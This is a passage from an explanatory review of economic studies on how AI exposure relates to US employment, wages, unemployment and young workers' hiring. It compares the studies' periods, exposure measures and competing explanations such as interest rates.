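Women without degrees more often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives, jobs in which AI can do more of the tasks. That may explain some of their losses. But Pew compared men and women within the same occupations, so differences in the jobs they hold explain at most part of the gap.

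AI may not be the reason either. In payroll records reported by Fortune (2026), women's entry-level employment also grew more slowly than men's, but the gap was about the same whether or not AI could do much of the job. If AI were causing the gap, the gap should be wider in more exposed occupations. The two analyses cover different workers, so both could be right.

Pew's figures also can't show when the growth happened. If an occupation grew by 15% before 2023 and then shrank by 3%, its average for 2023 to 2026 would still be well above its average for 2017 to 2019.

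### Lower employment since late 2022

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found the opposite in a comparison that started later. They used the same household survey as Pew, but compared October 2022 through March 2023 with October 2024 through March 2025.

They also measured how much each occupation's exposure had risen as AI developed. They asked language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, what percentage of each O*NET task AI could do at five stages of development, from machine learning before ChatGPT to AI agents that complete whole tasks with little supervision. The exposure of customer service representatives, for example, rose from about 50% with early chatbots to more than 80% with later models that can reason.

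Dominski and Lee found that employment did worse in the occupations where AI's abilities had expanded most. Larger increases in exposure were also associated with higher unemployment and shorter hours in people's main jobs. Unemployment rose mostly in the first year and employment fell mostly in the second.

Occupations that rely heavily on analysis and complex problem-solving had larger declines, while some manual occupations gained jobs. The associations were stronger for men than for women. This finding and Pew's results could both be true despite the apparent conflict, since men could have gained jobs in exposed occupations between 2019 and 2022 and lost some afterwards.

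The main weakness of this study is that it starts in late 2022, when technology companies and other office employers were at the end of a hiring boom and interest rates were rising quickly. Employers that had hired too many people would have cut back even without AI, and many of those people worked in exposed occupations. The survey also wasn't designed to give reliable figures for individual occupations, so Dominski and Lee left out those with few respondents. Their results held when they changed the minimum number of respondents.

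### Wages at the most exposed end

Employers can also respond to AI by paying workers less. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a July report from the investment firm Apollo, covers both wages and employment. It uses BLS data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure. Only 5.8 million people, about 3.7% of the labor force, work in the highly exposed occupations.

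They compared the change in highly exposed occupations after 2022 with the change in all the others:

log(real wage) = occupation effect + year effect + b × (highly exposed, 2023 or later)

The occupation effect removes permanent differences between occupations, such as the higher pay of programmers, and the year effect removes changes that affect every occupation equally. For real wages, b was −0.067, which means that wages in highly exposed occupations were about 6.5% lower from 2023 on than if they had kept pace with the others. Edlich and Slok describe this as slower wage growth, but the 6.5% is a single gap between two periods, not an annual loss.

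The gap was largest in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, at about 10%, and was not statistically significant in the highest-paid quarter. The estimate for service occupations was even larger, but it comes from a small sample that Edlich and Slok treat with caution.

The estimated effect on employment (b) was −0.064, with a standard error of 0.087, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 21% to a gain of about 11%, so the estimate is too imprecise to show that employment in these occupations did not fall.

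Edlich and Slok suggest that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff. Their data don't measure companies' productivity or profits, so this remains a guess. A shortage of workers in manual and in-person jobs could produce the same gap by raising pay in the less exposed occupations. The Chicago figures are consistent with that. Average wages, not adjusted for inflation, rose by 25% in the least exposed occupations from 2019 to 2024 and by about 22% in the most exposed.

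### Unemployment up to early 2026

*AI and Jobs: The Final Word*, an August 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, found no sign that AI was putting people out of work. They divided workers into five equal groups by the Felten score. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.94 points in the least exposed fifth.

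People who lose work to AI might retire or change occupations instead of becoming unemployed, so Eckhardt and Goldschlag also checked for that. The share of highly exposed workers leaving the labor force had been roughly flat since 2022. These workers were no more likely to change occupations than before the pandemic, and they were less likely to move to a less exposed occupation than in 2018.

They repeated the analysis with four other exposure scores and found broadly similar trends. With two of them, however, unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, which is the opposite direction from the main result. The difference was 0.2 points with GPT-4's ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* and 0.3 points with a similar score.

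In March 2026, Anthropic compared unemployment rates for the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% with none. The gap had widened slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Anthropic estimated that its method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. Unemployment in the most exposed quarter was about 3%, so the method would easily have detected a doubling to 6%, comparable to the national rise during the 2007–2009 recession. It would probably have missed a rise from 3% to 3.5%, even though that would mean one-sixth more people out of work.

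### Slower job finding in 2026

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, Cleveland Fed, November 2026) found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. Unemployed people in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but workers are not losing or leaving their jobs at a faster rate.

A short calculation shows how this raises unemployment without any increase in layoffs. If a share s of workers become unemployed each month and a share f of unemployed people find work, the unemployment rate settles at:

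unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

If s is 1% and f is 30%, the unemployment rate is 1 ÷ 31, or 3.2%. If f falls to 25% and s doesn't change, the rate rises to 1 ÷ 26, or 3.8%. That 0.6-point increase is too small for Anthropic's method to detect reliably, so Kaymak's finding and Anthropic's could both be correct.

Two August 2026 articles from the Richmond Fed also point to a decline in job finding. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that the job-finding rate had fallen more for workers in highly exposed occupations. It had also fallen more for people with stable employment histories than for those who move in and out of work.

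However, AI exposure explains only part of the national decline. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculated that less exposed workers account for roughly half of the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023, and they called AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor". Something else, such as a general slowdown in hiring, must have made it harder for less exposed workers to find jobs, and it probably affected exposed workers too.

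In a September Dallas Fed article, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Tucker Smith (2026) concluded that generative AI has probably reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

Private analysts have seen similar signs. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report from the investment bank Goldman Sachs that linked industries' AI exposure to higher unemployment outside the technology sector, in finance, telecommunications, technical services and administration. Wilkins also cites the financial researcher Eric Basmajian, who found that productivity growth in information, professional services and finance had risen from 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022.

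Wilkins notes that these figures may reflect smaller workforces rather than higher output. The pattern may also have causes specific to the United States after the pandemic.

The next year of data should help to separate the effects of AI from those of a general hiring slowdown. In late September, the economics newsletter *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) reported growing evidence that the labor market's recovery was regaining momentum. If other workers find jobs more easily but those from exposed occupations do not, AI will become a more likely explanation.

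### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the period they cover, the workers they count as exposed and the outcome they measure:

| Study | Periods compared | Exposed group | Result for exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broady and colleagues | 2019 and 2024 | 38 occupations | Employment up 4% |
| Smith (Pew) | 2017–2019 and January 2023–June 2026 | No cut-off | Faster employment growth, mostly for men |
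| Dominski and Lee | Winter 2022–23 and winter 2024–25 | No cut-off; uses the rise in exposure | Lower employment, higher unemployment |
| Edlich and Slok (Apollo) | 2015–2022 and 2023–2025 | Observed exposure of at least 0.5 | Lower real wages, no detectable effect on employment |
| Eckhardt and Goldschlag | 2022 and early 2025 | Top fifth of workers | Smaller rise in unemployment than the least exposed |
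| Anthropic | Before and after ChatGPT's release | Top quarter of workers | No clear change in unemployment |

The start date may matter most in whether a study finds growth or losses. In the Chicago data, the most exposed occupations grew about 5 points more than the least exposed from 2019 to 2024, but about 4 points less from 2022 to 2024. Both comparisons use the same occupations, exposure score and employment survey. Pew and Chicago measured from before the pandemic and found growth, while Dominski and Lee measured from late 2022 and found losses.

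The cut-off matters because a broad group can hide an effect on a small number of workers. Suppose AI raises unemployment by 2 percentage points, but only among the most exposed 4% of workers. Unemployment among the most exposed quarter would then rise by an average of 2 × (4 ÷ 25), or 0.32 points, well below what Anthropic could detect. A narrow group avoids this problem but contains fewer occupations, so its results are less precise, as Apollo's employment estimate shows.

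Studies that use Anthropic's observed exposure score also follow a somewhat different set of workers from studies that use other scores. Edlich and Slok found that observed exposure had correlations of only 0.55 to 0.65 with four other scores. The Felten score and the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings, which both measure what AI could do, had a correlation of 0.85 with each other.

Employment and unemployment can also rise at the same time. Suppose an occupation has 1,000,000 workers and 30,000 unemployed people whose last job was in it. Three years later, it has 1,020,000 workers and 42,000 unemployed. Employment has grown by 2%, but the unemployment rate has risen from 2.9% to 4.0% because the number of people who want this work has grown faster than the number of jobs. Studies of this occupation could therefore report growth or harm, depending on whether they measured employment or unemployment.

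Most of these data also predate the wide use of AI agents that can complete long tasks with little help. The Chicago figures end in 2024, and Dominski and Lee's data and Eckhardt and Goldschlag's data both end in early 2025. Pew's data run to June 2026, but Pew averages them with data from 2023, when most workers had only basic chatbots.

### Official projections to 2034

BLS expects employment to grow somewhat more slowly in occupations where people already use AI for much of the work. Anthropic compared its observed exposure scores with BLS projections for 2024 to 2034, giving more weight to larger occupations. For each additional 10 percentage points of exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. An occupation with 75% exposure, such as computer programming, would on average have projected growth 4.5 points lower over the decade than one with no exposure.

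The relationship between observed exposure and projected growth is weak, and it disappears when the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings replace observed exposure. The projections reflect the judgment of BLS analysts, who may have taken AI into account, so they are not independent evidence of its effects. According to Anthropic, past BLS projections have usually been right about which occupations would grow, but extending earlier trends would have predicted growth almost as well.

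## Are young workers in exposed occupations losing out?

In payroll records that run to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen in the more exposed occupations since late 2022 and risen in the less exposed ones. The fall is mainly because employers are hiring fewer young workers. Among older workers, there is no comparable gap between more and less exposed occupations. Researchers disagree about how much of the gap among young workers AI caused, because demand for workers in exposed occupations began to weaken months before ChatGPT came out.

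### How a growing occupation can lose young workers

Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 80 of them aged 22 to 25. Over three years the young group shrinks by 15%, to 68, while the older group grows by 5%, from 920 to 966. The occupation now has 1,034 workers, 3.4% more than before. A study of whole occupations would show this growth but not the losses among young workers.

This can happen without anyone losing a job. People leave the young group every year when they turn 26, and the group shrinks if employers don't hire enough young people to replace them.

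### Payroll records up to June 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford updated in August 2026. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million Americans. Their main sample follows the same employers every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using GPT-4's ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* and giving half credit to tasks that need additional software.

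From November 2022 to June 2026, employment among workers of all ages grew only slightly less in the most exposed fifth of occupations (about 4%) than in the whole sample (6%). Among 22- to 25-year-olds, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed group had also grown by 10%, the group would have 110 young workers for every 100 it had in November 2022. It has about 89, which is 19% fewer.

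At the start, about 57% of these young workers were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Growth in the other occupations made up for most of the loss there, so total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%.

The next table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths, using a smaller set of employers with records back to 2018.

| Age | Growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
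|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 points |
| 26–30 | −4.8 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 |

Only the figure for the youngest group is statistically significant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then checked whether employers were hiring fewer young people or more young people were leaving. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed at all ages and exposure levels. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so layoffs can't explain the employment gap. A difference in hiring rates that emerged after 2022 can explain it.

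The results also depend on whether people use AI for automation or augmentation, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured with Anthropic's data on Claude. In a regression that included both kinds of use and total use, one standard deviation more automation was associated with employment growth 9.8 points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds and 3.6 points lower among 26- to 30-year-olds. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but it was associated with growth 2.4 points higher among workers aged 41 to 49.

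This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI contributes, since higher interest rates would not obviously do more damage where people use AI to automate tasks. But Anthropic released these data between March 2025 and April 2026, so they may not reflect how employers were using AI when hiring first slowed.

The age difference may exist because AI can replace codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score 7,514 job titles on how much the work relies on each kind. Young people's employment grew more slowly in jobs that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. After they controlled for education, only the second result remained significant. The Dallas Fed has also reported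 rising wages in exposed occupations that place a high value on experience.

### Changes in the headline estimate

The first version of the Stanford study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised the figure to 16% in November 2025, and it is now 19%.

These figures overstate how quickly the gap has grown, because the method changed. The first two estimates, but not the 19%, were adjusted for changes at each employer, in effect comparing young people in different occupations at the same company. By the newer method, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by 4 points in eleven months.

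The estimates that adjust for changes at each employer have become less certain. ADP's records lack job titles for about 30% of the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now fill in many of these from the same person's other records, and they have improved the matching of occupation codes. Under the sample rules of August 2025, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth is now about 5%, less than half the earlier estimate, and is no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimated decline for the second most exposed fifth is still about 12%. With looser rules that keep more employers in the sample, the declines are about 7% and 11%, and both are statistically significant.

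### Fewer people entering exposed jobs

A national survey also shows a decline among young workers, though a smaller one. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a January 2026 Dallas Fed article by Atkinson and Yamco, uses the Current Population Survey, which covers about 100,000 people. It divides occupations into three groups by AI exposure, each with about a third of all workers. Among people aged 20 to 24, the share working in the most exposed group fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

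They estimate that this would have added at most 0.1 percentage points to national unemployment. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labor force, and 9% of 0.9 points is about 0.08 points.

Atkinson and Yamco looked at three possible causes of the decline. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to move from a job into unemployment. Those who were unemployed found work less often, but so did every other group. The clearest difference was among people entering the labor force, such as new graduates. The share of young entrants who went straight into a highly exposed job has fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023, while the share who went into jobs with low exposure has held steady. Atkinson and Yamco did not find this pattern in past business cycles, though they caution that education or another factor linked to exposure could explain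 it.

Unemployment figures may not show this problem because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who can't find programming work and last worked in a café counts as an unemployed café worker. Studies can therefore find little change in unemployment among programmers even if graduates are struggling to find programming jobs.

In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment did not clearly differ between companies that used AI intensively and other companies.

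### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

The main objection to blaming AI is that demand for workers in exposed occupations weakened too early. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) uses 238 million online job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. Advertisements in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, around when the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. They then fell sharply through the rest of the year.

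Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, also doubt that employers could have replaced junior staff so quickly. In the original Stanford results, almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with privacy and security guarantees for companies, launched that August. Even in the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 6% of large businesses said they used AI to produce goods or services.

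They argue that a general hiring freeze could look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of every age from 22 to 65, and for a year nobody joins or leaves:

| Age group | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 300 |
| 26–30 | 500 | 500 |
| 31–34 | 400 | 400 |

During a hiring freeze, the youngest group loses its 25-year-olds, who turn 26, and gains no new 22-year-olds. Every other group in the table replaces the people who age out with people who age in. If the freeze were deeper in exposed occupations, perhaps because of higher interest rates, young people in those occupations would fall behind even if employers treated all ages alike.

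Advertisements for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as this argument predicts. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), published on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, reported the same pattern. It also found that the gap in advertisements between exposed and other occupations opened before ChatGPT's release and stopped growing after 2023. In Texas, however, the Dallas Fed found that advertisements kept falling at existing employers that were more exposed to AI. They were down 5% to 6% by mid-2024 and 8% to 9% by early 2026.

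In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (January 2026, revised October 2026), Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues calculated the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming unemployment benefits, by state and month, from 2015 to October 2025. This chance is usually lower in exposed occupations, but the difference began to shrink in early 2022 and has disappeared in some quarters since 2023.

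The change closely followed interest rates. When Frank and colleagues left rates out of their regression, ChatGPT's launch seemed to have a large effect on exposed occupations. Once they allowed those occupations to respond differently to interest rates, the launch explained almost nothing. But rates rose steeply only once in these years, just as generative AI was spreading, so the regression has limited power to separate their effects. Unemployment risk was also unusually low in early 2022, so some of the later increase was a return to normal.

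Many new graduates can't claim unemployment benefits, so Frank and colleagues also analyzed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Compared with the classes of 2013 to 2020 at the same point after graduation, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were underrepresented in the most exposed tenth of jobs. The shortfall began before ChatGPT and changed little when it launched. These graduates were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, which suggests that the graduate job market was weak in general.

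They also used course syllabi to measure how much graduates had studied skills that language models have. After ChatGPT's launch, graduates with more of this coursework found jobs faster. This is some evidence that AI has not made such training worthless, but the difference was small, and the students chose their own courses.

### The Stanford team's response

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied in February that AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than other occupations. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. They also conceded part of the argument about timing. When they adjusted for changes at each employer, the decline among exposed young workers became significant only in 2024, so other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier decline.

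Their August version tests several explanations by adding controls to the comparison between the most and least exposed fifths:

| Controls | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not significant) |

Interest rates make almost no difference in this test. But its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. The gap was also similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies or computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring can't fully explain it.

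Education matters much more, and its role is harder to interpret. If graduates were struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the estimate that controls for education is better. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

Frank and colleagues think the drop in the estimate fits a weak job market for graduates in general. But a weak graduate market can't easily explain why exposed workers up to age 30 have also fallen behind in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

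Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that the decline is more than the end of a pandemic boom. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points, which reversed the boom that had ended by November 2022 and left relative employment about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level.

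They add that the gap kept growing after interest rates stabilized and began to fall. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because one lasting cut in hiring can reduce the number of young workers for years. If an occupation that used to hire 100 people a year at age 22 starts hiring 80, its 22-to-25 group shrinks by 20 a year for four years, from 400 to 320. A cut made in 2022 could therefore still widen the gap in 2026. But employers would have had to keep hiring low throughout, and the longer interest rates fall without a recovery, the less likely rates are to have been the main cause.

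### Disagreement about the size of the gap and its cause

The national gap may be much smaller than the gap in ADP's records. In the ADP sample, young workers' employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from 2022 to 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey, it grew only 2.2 points less, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. ADP's clients tend to be larger than the average employer, and young people may have found similar work at companies outside the sample.

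Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers did slightly worse in the ADP records but much better in the survey. The Census Bureau changed how it weights its 2024 responses, which accounts for some of the difference. Without the weights, the national gap is 4.7 points.

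Better data on which employers use AI would help settle AI's role. ADP's data don't identify employers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states by how much people use Claude. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and it fell least where use was lightest. But the states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology and finance jobs they have.

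Brookings reviewed the evidence on AI's current effects, including the 2025 version of the Stanford study, and called it "inconclusive" and claims of harm to particular groups "premature", partly because results can depend on which exposure score is used. Exposed occupations also differ from others in how pandemic overhiring, remote work and tariffs affected them, and in how much they rely on immigrant workers. Brookings adds that earlier technologies took years or decades to affect economic data, and that executives may blame AI for layoffs rather than admit they hired too many people.

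The August 2026 results largely resolve the concern about exposure scores, because young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth still fell by 10% to 13% when five other scores were used. The other differences between occupations remain a problem. The Stanford team has tested some of them, such as remote work, but not tariffs or reliance on immigrant workers. Even for remote work, the results differ by dataset. In ADP's records, AI exposure still predicts a fall in the share of new hires who are young after controlling for remote work, but researchers using online professional profiles found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI.
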